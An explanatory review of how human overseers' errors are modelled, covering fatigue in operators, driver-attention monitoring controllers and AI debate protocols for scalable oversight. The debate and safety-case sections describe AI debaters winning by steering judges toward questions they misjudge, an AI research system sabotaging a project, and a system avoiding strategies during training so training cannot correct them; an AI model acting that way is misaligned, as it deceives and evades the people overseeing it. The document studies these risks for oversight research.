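*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) builds this kind of decline into a system that learns which cases to refer to a human. It cites a curve in which radiologists reading mammograms find 78 per cent of cancers at first but 66 per cent after 100 readings, which corresponds to f = 0.85. However, the largest study of radiologists at work found no such decline.

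### Does performance really decline?

Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators and call their numbers fictional. They took the direction of each effect from research on human performance. One study they cite found that response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70 to 80 per cent of the initial rate, consistent with f = 0.7.

Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Norman Mackworth studied it during the Second World War by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. According to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a recent retrospective still ranks the decrement among the most robust findings in attention research.

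Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where nobody suffers if a participant misses a signal. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found 608 studies of the decrement in a medical database but only four earlier studies of people doing their real jobs:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Wartime radar | Detection fell after 30 to 45 minutes |
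| Air traffic radar, 16 operators | No decline |
| Airport baggage screening | No difference between 20-minute sessions and sessions of up to 60 minutes |
| Breast screening in Norway | Over the first 100 cases, cancers detected fell by 5 per cent and false alarms by 19 per cent |

Their own study covers more than a million women in England and 360 experts. The experts' cancer detection rate did not change over 200 consecutive cases. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 per cent, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In the drone model, f would be 1 for finding cancers and slightly above 1 for overall accuracy.

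The experts chose when to take breaks, so those who felt tired could stop. But the pattern was the same in sessions of every length. It also appeared when two experts read the same cases in opposite orders, so easier cases at the end of a session cannot explain it. The pattern is good evidence against a universal fatigue threshold, but weaker evidence about drone operators, who may not be able to set their own pace.

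Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts may have become more reluctant to recall anyone, rather than better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. That reluctance reduces false alarms and could in principle increase missed cancers, a change that a single accuracy figure can't represent. If drone operators also become more reluctant to raise an alarm, they may ask for fewer repeat images as a shift goes on. The mission would then get faster, the opposite of what the drone model predicts, and operators might accept more bad images.

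### Workload, boredom and complacency

Researchers also disagree about what causes the decrement. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* (2024) describes two families of theory. In overload theories, watching for rare signals uses up limited mental resources, so harder tasks should make the decline worse. Underload theories attribute the decline to boredom, so easier tasks should make it worse. A controller that could adjust an operator's workload would need to know which applies. Feng and colleagues assume that accuracy is never higher under high workload than under low. Wang and Pinto cite evidence that performance also suffers when workload is low, so a quiet night shift might belong in the worse of the model's two workload states.

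Wang and Pinto point out that workload has no commonly accepted formal definition. Researchers infer it from performance, people's own ratings or physical signals, and these measures can give different results. The number of drones is also a poor guide to workload. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study of people who supervise delivery drones, criticises a simulation tool that adds the same workload for each extra drone, because this doesn't match field work. The study suggests a logarithmic function, under which going from 10 drones to 20 adds only as much workload as going from 1 to 2.

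*Complacency* means, roughly, checking automation too rarely because it usually works. In one study that Wang and Pinto describe, people missed more of the automation's failures when it was more reliable. Neither the drone model nor the referral example allows for this, because in both the operator's accuracy doesn't depend on how good the software is. Some critics dismiss complacency, workload, trust and situation awareness as "folk models", common-sense labels with little science behind them. Defenders of the last three reply that many experiments and computational models support them.

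This dispute matters less for the fatigue threshold than for the workload states. T and f describe how accuracy changes with the number of images, which an experimenter can measure without defining fatigue. The workload states are harder to test because the model distinguishes high workload from low only by the operator's lower accuracy.

*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, bases its operator model on an experiment in which 36 people judged whether a drone's camera view matched its reported position, which an attacker might have falsified. In 641 attempts, people who compared road patterns were wrong 15 per cent of the time, and those who relied on terrain or landmarks were wrong about 20 per cent of the time. The participants flew missions with high and low workload, but the model leaves out both workload and skill.

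For the referral example, researchers would need to measure whether a tired operator is less accurate than the software on medium images. Distinguishing an accuracy of 0.80 from 0.85 takes about 430 images, at a 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Operators who had already passed the supposed threshold would have to judge all of these images.

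## Driver monitoring: attention as a state that changes and is only partly seen

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and step in, was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

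The car relied on its driver to brake in an emergency, so its safety depended on her paying attention at that moment. The drone operator's accuracy in the last section could only decline, but a driver's attention can also recover. A car can detect these changes only indirectly, through signs such as eye movements.

### Rates and rewards

Safe-SCAD, a University of York project, designs a controller that tries to keep the driver attentive. In the version that Calinescu and colleagues described in 2021, the driver is attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. An attentive driver could respond to a takeover request in time even at top speed. If the driver is inattentive, the car will soon need its fallback manoeuvre. The semi-attentive level gives the controller a chance to act early. The controller can use two alerts, such as a sound and a vibration, and can choose between two speeds for the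 car.

The model is a *continuous-time Markov chain*, in which changes can happen at any moment and each one has a rate. If a driver leaves a state at rate r, the average wait is 1/r, and the probability of leaving within time t is

$1 - e^{-rt}$

An invented version with two levels of attention shows how this works. Suppose an attentive driver loses attention at a rate of 0.1 per minute, which means after 10 minutes on average. The probability of a lapse within 5 minutes is then about 0.39. Without help, the driver recovers after 2 minutes on average (a rate of 0.5 per minute). With an alert, recovery takes 20 seconds (a rate of 3). In the long run, the driver is inattentive for this share of the time:

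$\dfrac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.5} \approx 0.17 \text{ without the alert,} \qquad \dfrac{0.1}{0.1 + 3} \approx 0.03 \text{ with it}$

To compare controllers, the model adds *rewards*, which are numbers that accumulate during a run. Despite the name, they can also measure costs. Let risk grow by 1 for each minute of inattention at the normal 60 km/h and by 0.5 at half speed, and let nuisance grow by 1 for each minute of alert. These are the expected totals for a four-hour drive:

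| Response to inattention | Risk | Nuisance | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 0 | 240 km |
| Slow down | 20 | 0 | 220 km |
| Alert | 8 | 8 | 240 km |
| Alert and slow down | 4 | 8 | 236 km |

All four are *Pareto optimal*, because improving on any of them in one column means doing worse in another. A controller that also alerted attentive drivers, with no effect on them, would raise nuisance to 240 without improving any other column, so a search would discard it.

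These totals are averages, so a limit on expected risk does not limit how badly a particular trip can go. One eight-minute lapse also adds as much to the risk measure as 24 lapses of 20 seconds, although it leaves the car without a usable driver for much longer at a stretch.

Constant rates also imply that a driver who has been attentive for an hour is exactly as likely to become inattentive in the next minute as one who has just looked back at the road. This is wrong if drivers' vigilance declines over time. An engineer could add states for the time already spent driving, but each would need its own rates.

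### Searching 8^16 controllers

In Safe-SCAD's model, the controller has eight settings, because each of two alerts can be on or off and the car can travel at two speeds. When the driver is attentive, the controller always switches the alerts off and returns to normal speed. Otherwise it chooses one of the eight settings, and its choice can depend on whether the driver is semi-attentive or inattentive and on which setting is already active. With eight options in each of these 16 situations, there are $8^{16}$, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers. A timer keeps reactivating the controller while the driver is not fully attentive, so the controller can try a second alert if the first one fails.

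Calinescu and colleagues search these controllers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. A probabilistic model checker calculates each candidate's expected risk, nuisance and progress. For a four-hour drive, the search took 98.58 seconds on a small desktop computer.

The result is an approximate *Pareto front*, a set of controllers that offer different trade-offs between the three measures. The model checker's totals are correct for each controller in the set, given the model, but the search may have missed better controllers. With a population of 7,000 and 1,000 iterations, it tried at most one in 40 million of the possible candidates. A designer still has to decide how much nuisance a given reduction in risk is worth.

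### What DeepTake predicts

Safe-SCAD's controller is designed to get its information about the driver from DeepTake, the neural network by Pakdamanian and colleagues. DeepTake makes three predictions about what would happen if the car issued a takeover request:

- *Intention*: whether the driver would respond at all.
- *Time*: how long the driver would take, in three classes.
- *Quality*: how well the driver would then control the car, also in three classes.

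Its data come from eye-tracking glasses, smartwatch-style sensors for heart rate and skin conductance, the car and a questionnaire. It also uses information about what the driver is doing, such as reading or using a phone. For each takeover, it uses only the 10 seconds before the request, because the car needs the prediction before it decides what to do.

In tests with data from a driving simulator, DeepTake predicted takeover intention correctly in 96 per cent of cases, takeover time in 93 per cent and takeover quality in 83 per cent. Earlier systems that predicted time or quality reached 61 to 79 per cent. If DeepTake's errors are independent, all three predictions are right together in about 74 per cent of cases.

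Safe-SCAD combines the predictions into a level of attention. A driver who is predicted not to respond counts as inattentive. For other drivers, the level depends on the predicted time and quality of their response and on the car's speed, since a slow response matters less at low speed.

### What DeepTake's errors do to the proof

An accuracy figure does not show which errors the network makes. Suppose a driver is inattentive in 100 of 1,000 test cases, and a network is right in 93 per cent of them all. The 70 errors could all be false alarms about an attentive driver, or they could all be inattentive cases classified as attentive, in which case the network would have missed 70 per cent of the inattentive cases. Feng therefore wants evaluations to examine false predictions of readiness as well as average accuracy.

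Safe-SCAD's Markov model has no variable for the network's prediction. Its controller responds to the driver's true level of attention, so the calculated totals are correct only if the network is never wrong.

In the two-level example, if the network misses one lapse in five completely, the driver has to recover from those lapses without an alert. The average lapse then lasts 40 seconds instead of 20, and the expected risk with the "alert" controller rises from 8 to 15. Nuisance falls from 8 to 6, so the driver might well prefer the faulty monitor.

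Calinescu and colleagues accept DeepTake's errors because of the fallback manoeuvre, a protection the Tempe car lacked. They leave extending Safe-SCAD to professional test drivers for later. They also planned a safeguard that lowers the estimated level of attention when small changes in the sensor data could alter the network's prediction. This should catch more lapses but also cause more unnecessary alerts.

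### Putting the errors into the model

A later method from York, DeepDECS, includes the network's errors in the calculation. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, apply it to driver attention in three steps:

1. They run the network on test data for which they know the right answer and count how often it mistakes each level for another. If it classified 10 of 100 inattentive cases as attentive, the model would use a probability of 0.10 for that error.
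2. They give the model separate variables for the true level and the estimated level. Risk depends on the true level, but the controller's choice can depend only on the estimate.
3. They search for controllers as before.

The controller can also account for how trustworthy each estimate is. One check accepts an estimate if the network's confidence, corrected for overconfidence, is at least 0.8. Another accepts an estimate if small changes to the input would not change it.

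Suppose 8 of the 10 missed inattentive cases fail a check, and 10 of every 100 attentive drivers are correctly classified but also fail it. A controller that alerts the driver whenever an "attentive" estimate fails the check will catch those 8 misses but needlessly disturb 10 of every 100 attentive drivers. The search can determine whether this trade-off is worthwhile. Adding a check can never make the best available controllers worse, because controllers that don't use it remain available.

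The driver study uses three alerts and a 45-minute trip. It limits expected risk to 100 and expected nuisance to 6,000, on scales the researchers chose. They first designed controllers as if the network were always right. These controllers' actual results differed from the predicted ones, and none met both limits. When the model included the network's errors, the search found controllers that met both.

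The preprint by Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, measures how far each set of controllers is from the best trade-offs possible with perfect sensing:

| Checks in use | Average distance from the ideal trade-offs |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| Robustness | 78 |
| Confidence | 48 |
| Both | 41 |

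The confidence check brings most of the benefit and takes 0.2 milliseconds per prediction, while running both takes about 110 milliseconds. Even 110 milliseconds is very short compared with the 30 seconds over which the UN rules for lane keeping assess whether a driver is available. The distances probably reflect nuisance more than risk, because nuisance is on a much larger scale.

DeepDECS could produce results that are too optimistic because it treats error rates from a finite test set as exact, which is strictly correct only for an infinitely large one. The uncertainty sets used for drivers recorded in a simulator would be a natural remedy.

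The second assumption is more worrying. The model draws a new classification at every check, with probabilities that depend only on the driver's true attention level at that moment. If the network misses an inattentive driver 20 per cent of the time, the chance of five misses in a row in the model is only 0.03 per cent. But the network may misclassify a driver every time if the driver's glasses interfere with the eye tracker. If all the errors were of this kind, the chance of five misses in a row would be 20 per cent. An engineer could add a variable for drivers who are hard to classify, and use test recordings to measure how long errors last.

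### When the reading is six seconds old

A sensor can also detect a driver's state correctly but late. In *Integrating Neurophysiological Sensors and Driver Models*, Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019) studied drivers under time pressure and measured their frustration with near-infrared light, which shows changes in the brain's blood oxygen. Blood oxygen responds slowly, so the sensor detects frustration only about six seconds after it begins.

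The driver in this study is waiting at a junction to turn across the path of an automated car, which they do not supervise. Frustration may tempt them to turn into a gap that is too short. Their car sends the sensor readings to the automated car by radio.

The waiting car needs about 2 seconds to start moving, which leaves about 4 seconds of the delay for the controller to handle. The automated car therefore starts checking the readings when it is six gaps from the junction. A single sign of frustration counts until the waiting car has gone, and the automated car responds by slowing down to open a safe gap.

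Remembering an old reading makes sense for frustration, which is likely to last as long as the wait. It would work less well for attention because, in the two-level example, a driver who was inattentive six seconds ago, with the alert sounding, has about a 26 per cent chance of having recovered.

Damm and colleagues calculated that, in the worst possible traffic, the controller reduces the risk of the driver turning through too short a gap from 0.97 to 0.296. They assumed that the sensor detects 78 per cent of frustrated drivers, so missed detections alone would leave a risk of $0.97 \times 0.22 \approx 0.21$. The rest of the 0.296 presumably comes from frustration that begins too late for the car to detect it.

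The 78 per cent figure is also doubtful. It comes from a 12-person experiment in which the sensor's overall accuracy was 78.1 per cent, and overall accuracy can differ from the share of frustrated drivers detected.

### Updating the driver model during a takeover

Safe-SCAD's driver model stays the same throughout a trip. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, update theirs ten times a second, starting when the driver takes control. *Bounded rationality* means acting sensibly within the limits of one's perception and time. They trained a simulated driver by trial and error on a virtual motorway, with four adjustable limits:

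- how badly the driver misjudges the distance to nearby cars
- how badly the driver misjudges the distance to cars far away
- how strongly the driver reacts to things that are approaching fast
- the delay between a decision and the action.

The system estimates these four numbers from how the real driver drives, using a method called a *particle filter*. It keeps 20 guesses and simulates the last half-second with each. It gives more weight to guesses that reproduce what the car actually did, and it adds small random changes so the guesses can follow changes in the driver's state. The system then simulates the next three seconds and gives a warning if it predicts a collision.

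To test it, 41 people each took over 32 times in a simulator as their car approached roadworks. Sun and colleagues then ran three prediction methods on 200 takeovers that had ended in a collision. The table gives the share of collisions that each method predicted in time:

| Method | At least 0.5 s ahead | At least 1 s ahead | At least 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive driver model | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
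| Simulated driver without the four limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| All cars keep their speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

The adaptive model is far better than the others at spotting collisions early, but this test doesn't measure false alarms. A program that warned of a collision in every takeover would score 100 per cent. About 350 of the 1,312 takeovers ended in a collision, and with its score of 89.5 per cent, the model would give useful warnings in about 310 of them. If it also warned of a collision in 30 per cent of the other takeovers, it would raise nearly 290 false alarms.

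The system does not use eye tracking, so Sun and colleagues could use eye-tracking data to check whether the estimated numbers reflect the driver's state. When the two numbers for misjudging distance were unusually high, the driver's eye movements were also abnormal in more than three quarters of cases on average. However, many of these matches would occur by chance, because the criteria for eye movements label a third or more of all moments abnormal and any overlap counts as a match.

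A half-second of driving also gives little information about some of the limits. If a driver acts a full second after deciding, nothing they decide during that half-second affects the car until after it ends, so a one-second delay is hard to tell from a two-second delay.

### Keeping a proof up to date

Sun and colleagues predict collisions but do not prove anything about the car. Combining their approach with a proof is difficult because a conditional guarantee holds for a particular H, and H changes during the drive.

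Calinescu and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a car could synthesise a new controller when a driver's transition rates change significantly. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to do something similar for a robot. When the neural network is updated, the system measures the new error rates and builds a new controller from them.

That is realistic for habits that change over weeks. But if each search takes 98.58 seconds, Sun and colleagues' driver model will have changed almost a thousand times before the new controller is ready. For changes that fast, it makes more sense to choose a range for each of the driver's parameters in advance and prove the property for all values in these ranges. The car would then only have to check that its estimates stay within the ranges and start the fallback if they don't.

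Each driver's rates also take time to learn. In the two-level example with the alert, a driver has about 23 lapses in a four-hour drive, enough to estimate their rate of losing attention to within about 40 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The car's own alerts complicate the measurement. A sound may make the driver look up before they have understood the traffic, and the network then classifies them as attentive and the controller switches the alert off. Feng points out that an eye tracker can record a prompted glance and a spontaneous one the same way, even though they mean different things. A predictor that works for new drivers may therefore fail with a new pattern of alerts, so Feng recommends testing new drivers and new alert patterns separately.

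### Which rates come from measurements?

| Model | Measured, or easy to measure | Assumed, or still to be measured |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-SCAD | How fast the controller works | How fast drivers lose and regain attention with each combination of alerts and speed |
| DeepDECS | The network's error rates on simulator data | Whether errors at successive checks are independent |
| Damm and colleagues | How often drivers accept a short gap | How fast frustration builds up |
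| Sun and colleagues | How drivers steer and brake after a takeover | How far and how fast the four limits can vary |

Even the measured entries rest on small samples. In Damm and colleagues' study, the 0.97 probability that a frustrated driver accepts a short gap in front of an automated car comes from the seven male participants. The researchers also assumed that frustration builds up over an average of eight missed gaps. They based this on the slope of one participant's brain signal and say it needs further validation.

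Safe-SCAD's most important rates are the hardest to obtain. An engineer can work out the controller's rates by analysing how long its code takes to run, so an operation that takes 500 milliseconds has a rate of 2 per second. For the driver's rates, Calinescu and colleagues suggest using published studies, experiments and recordings from cars on the road. But they note that existing experiments contain little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive, which determines how often the controller has to act.

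With three levels of attention and eight settings, the model can need up to 48 driver rates. Estimating each to within about 20 per cent takes roughly 100 observed changes, or 4,800 in total. Researchers would also have to assess attention without using DeepTake, for example by stopping the simulator and asking drivers what is around them. Otherwise the rates would describe changes in DeepTake's predictions, including its errors, rather than changes in the driver's attention.

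## AI debate: the judge as an oracle with a limited share of errors

Unlike an attentive driver, who can usually see what the car is doing wrong, someone who judges the work of a more capable AI system may pay full attention and still miss a mistake. *Debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, adds a second AI system to look for the mistake. The two systems argue about an answer and narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for a human to settle. Training rewards whichever system wins. Papers on debate often call the debaters Alice, who defends an answer, and Bob, who attacks it.

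AI debate is based on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. This depends partly on the human judge, so proofs about debate also need a model of the judge.

### An expensive computation and a cheap check

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts from a computation M that would answer the question but requires too many resources to run. M is a set of instructions, some of which require a human's judgment. The paper models the human as an *oracle*, a black box that returns a yes or no to each question it is given.

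In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. M finds the published studies, drops those with clear flaws, keeps the randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and runs the statistics. The oracle judges whether each study has a clear flaw, and there may be hundreds of studies.

In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of M, including the answers she predicts the human would give. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the human checks only that step. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong and Bob can point to it, but if every step is right, he has no error to point to. The human answers the same number of questions however long M is.

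Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater wins against any strategy, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than running M would take.

People don't always agree, so in a second protocol the oracle answers at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. Alice now has to state that probability. Suppose she says that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a study, and Bob objects. Human raters then judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters. The correct side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that probability.

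The second protocol has an extra condition because small errors can add up. There must be a number K such that if every answer probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of M's final answer shifts by less than Kδ. For example, suppose a contract with 1,000 clauses counts as sound only if a human approves every one. Lowering each approval probability from 1 to 0.999 lowers the chance of overall approval to 0.37, so K has to be more than 600. The protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. If M takes one step per clause, that square root is about 32, so the protocol doesn't save work in this example.

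Even when $K$ is small, the "constant" number of human judgements can be very large. The published protocol requires $192\,d^2 \log 100$ answers to the disputed question, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up, or about 20 million answers for $K = 1$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were not trying to make this number small, and the version of the theorem they checked in the proof assistant Lean uses different constants. But the protocol has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability, and no realistically sized panel of raters could do that.

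### The judge defines the truth

In these theorems, the correct answer is whatever M would return if it consulted the human at every step. If three quarters of raters would wrongly call a sound study flawed, Alice has to say "three quarters" to win. The model therefore allows for random disagreement, but a mistake that most people share doesn't count as a mistake. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human answers accurately.

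The result guarantees that debate gives the right answer if M would have given the right answer with these humans. Checking the proof in Lean does not establish that M would have done so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case where a human is wrong about some subset of questions as an open problem.

Later protocols improve the debate but keep this judge. One problem they address is the *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Bob assigns probabilities to the parts of Alice's argument and doesn't have to find the flaw.

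*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets Bob reject an argument that depends too much on any one part. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the relevant papers support it, and Alice says two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers on her list don't support it, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing her by checking one at random. If she says 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single false entry could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rule, Alice loses if she makes an argument like that.

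When each paper needs an argument of its own, the chances of exposing a lie at each layer are multiplied together. With three layers, Bob exposes a lie with probability 1/64, so he needs about 190 runs to catch it with 95 per cent probability. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats the human purely as a black box can do substantially better on the same argument, so further progress would need some assumption about how human judgement works.

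### Letting Bob rewrite 1 per cent of the answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes an assumption of this kind. The post comes from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It models the human as a function

$H : X \to \Delta Y$

which takes a question from the set X and returns a probability distribution over the possible answers Y. The assumption, called G, is that the human is wrong about at most a small share of questions, though nobody knows which:

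$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\,[\,H \text{ is wrong on } x\,] \leq \varepsilon$

Here μ is a probability distribution over questions and ε is the limit on errors. Irving wants assumptions about people that are plausible in advance, that experiments can test and that are useful in proofs. (The next section's judge has a different role: in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the error limits apply to each check.)

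To protect the debate against these errors, Irving lets Bob choose a set of questions before it begins. The set may contain at most a share ε of all questions, as measured by μ. During the debate, Bob can replace the human's answer to any question in the set with any other answer.

Letting Bob change up to a share ε of the judge's answers stops Alice from exploiting the judge's errors. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 per cent, so the judge is wrong about at most 100. If Alice's claim is false and she is relying on those errors, Bob can choose those questions and put in the right answers.

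The cost falls on true claims, because Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Alice can win only if her argument survives any 100 changes:

| Alice's argument | What Bob needs to change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps, all of them necessary | 1 answer | Alice loses |
| A majority of 300 checks, with 180 in her favour | 30 answers | Alice loses |
| A majority of 300 checks, with 260 in her favour | 110 answers, but he can change only 100 | Alice wins |

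The judge's own mistakes also reduce Alice's margin. If 280 of the checks should be decided in her favor and the judge gets 20 of those wrong, she has 260 left before Bob does anything.

The restriction in the first row is serious for mathematical proofs, because a proof is a series of necessary steps. Alice could protect a step by asking about it in several ways and taking the majority answer, but she would need at least 201 versions of the question to still get the right result if 100 answers were changed. It would be better to leave such steps to software that can check them.

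Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a similar kind of robustness to do without Bob. They object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. In their protocols, a single system proves its result to a verifier. The result must stay the same if up to a share ε of the human answers used in the computation are changed. The verifier then needs to check only a number of answers roughly proportional to 1/ε. If the system has falsified more than 1 per cent of the answers, 300 random checks will expose it about 95 per cent of the time.

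Chen and colleagues count errors among the queries that the computation actually makes, whereas Irving's μ could be any distribution.

### When every debate ends on a question the judge gets wrong

The distribution μ could be either a *natural distribution*, such as the questions people normally deal with, or the *induced distribution*, the questions that trained debaters put to the judge.

Suppose again that the judge is wrong about 100 of 10,000 equally likely natural questions, so ε is 1 per cent. In an ordinary debate, without Bob's power to rewrite answers, the judge's error rate depends on where the debaters take the argument:

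| Questions that reach the judge, all equally often | Share that the judge gets wrong |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000, including the 100 misjudged ones | 10% |
| 200, including the 100 misjudged ones | 50% |
| Only the 100 misjudged ones | 100% |

Assumption G is true in every row, even the last, where the judge is always wrong. More generally, if no question is more than c times as common in debates as it is naturally, the judge's error rate is at most cε. A limit of 5 per cent would therefore require c to be at most 5, and nothing in the debaters' training keeps c low.

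Training may well increase the judge's share of errors. A debater defending a false claim wins by finding questions that the judge gets wrong, and training rewards winning. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly argues that when AI systems do research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Bob can rewrite answers, which could help even in the last row because he can correct all 100. But suppose the judge is right about those 100 questions and wrong about 100 others. Bob can then falsify every answer in the debate, and Alice can't prove anything about the subject, however strong her case. Measuring errors against natural questions can therefore make the protocol useless for specialised topics, which may be a tiny share of what people normally deal with.

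Measuring the judge's errors against the induced distribution limits Bob to 1 per cent of the questions that come up. Developers can see those questions by running the trained debaters. But G then becomes a much stronger assumption, because it requires the judge to be right 99 per cent of the time about questions chosen by two highly capable systems that are trying to win. The questions may be unlike any the judge has seen, and they can change whenever training resumes.

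A list of all the questions Bob wants to rewrite would also be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he rejects a given question, and he is reset after each one so that he can't adjust his answers based on earlier questions. Asking him about a random sample from μ shows whether he rejects too many. However, Cliff would have to work out in advance where the judge is likely to be wrong, which could be very hard. Irving doesn't yet know how to build up Cliff's choices gradually during the debate instead.

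### Choosing ε without an answer key

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could verify ε by experiment, since many of the questions we would want to ask have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replies that there are roughly two options.

One way to estimate ε is to have a team of experts with plenty of time recheck a sample of the judge's decisions. This requires the researchers to know μ, which Irving admits is hard. If the team rechecks 300 random questions and finds no errors, the researchers can be 95 per cent confident that the judge and the team disagree on less than about 1 per cent of questions. The estimate misses any error that the experts share with the judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, and experiments with human judges are the obvious way to look for them.

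The other option is to choose ε by what the system can still achieve. Developers would raise it until debate stopped making progress on the work they cared about, then lower it a little. Irving says this "isn't amazing" but expects to need such compromises. But this method sets the share of answers Bob may rewrite without measuring how often the judge is wrong. If Bob may rewrite 1 per cent of the answers and the judge is wrong on 3 per cent, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the procedure wouldn't reveal this.

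Wei Dai also doubts that many interesting claims have arguments robust enough to win. In one example, the judge is not a human but a perfect oracle for whether computer programs eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob can change the oracle's answers to all of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her answer without the oracle. This is an extreme case of the specialised-topic problem, and Irving's reply doesn't address it. The example is less worrying for a claim that draws on many ordinary questions, such as the claim that most studies of caffeine are sound.

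Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, wants a much richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a chosen direction. A single ε does not distinguish a judge's first decision of the day from the five-hundredth. The drone operator model included a fatigue threshold for this reason, but it did not include anyone trying to cause mistakes.

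### Where the judge appears in a safety case

A *safety case* sets out why a system should be safe where people plan to use it, with evidence for each step of the reasoning. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. It works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The argument has four main claims:

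1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. Playing the game well means giving correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. A few errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The human appears under the second claim, where M is a complete debate that explores every argument and counterargument and consults a judge at the end of each branch. For M's answers to be true, the judges must be accurate. Buhl and colleagues separately assume that human judgement has only limited systematic error and that the AI model that imitates human judges during training does too. They expect random errors to average out.

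For the human part, they suggest running trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can look up the right answers. They note that good results there may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have biases nobody has thought to test for, and that it is unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Among other remedies, they propose letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Bob's power to rewrite answers has a similar aim.

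Even a perfect judge wouldn't guarantee a correct conclusion. Alice might use a word in one sense in one part of an argument and in another sense elsewhere. Every individual answer could then be right and the conclusion still false, and no value of ε for the judge would account for this.

The sketch also uses ε, but for the share of the AI system's outputs that are wrong. The fourth claim depends on this share being small compared with the number of bad actions needed to do serious damage. Suppose sabotaging a project requires 20 bad actions and the system takes 1,000 actions in a run. If the error rate is 1 per cent and errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more errors is about 0.3 per cent. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the chance is more than half. A modest mistake about the quality of the judges could therefore invalidate the argument. Errors would also not be independent if the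 system were sabotaging the project deliberately.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Besides the problem with the judges, they lack a way to ensure that the system doesn't avoid certain strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. The sketch is still useful because it identifies what somebody would have to measure.

### Limiting the size of errors instead

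*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* contains a different kind of assumption about fallible supervisors. An AI agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe default, such as doing nothing. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, gives each action a score. The system then calculates a penalty for each action a in situation s by adding up how far the scores differ from those of the default action $a_0$:

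$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |\,q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\,|$

The agent chooses the action with the highest value of $U - \lambda\Delta$, where $U$ is the agent's own rating of the action, $\Delta$ represents the overseers' concerns, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to those concerns.

One of the paper's results assumes that overseer i's score is never off by more than $\sigma_i$. Let σ be the sum of the $\sigma_i$. Each term in the penalty compares two scores, so the penalty can be off by at most 2σ. If perfect scores would give every harmful action a penalty of at least κ, the actual penalty is at least κ − 2σ. If κ − 2σ is positive, a large enough λ rules out every harmful action.

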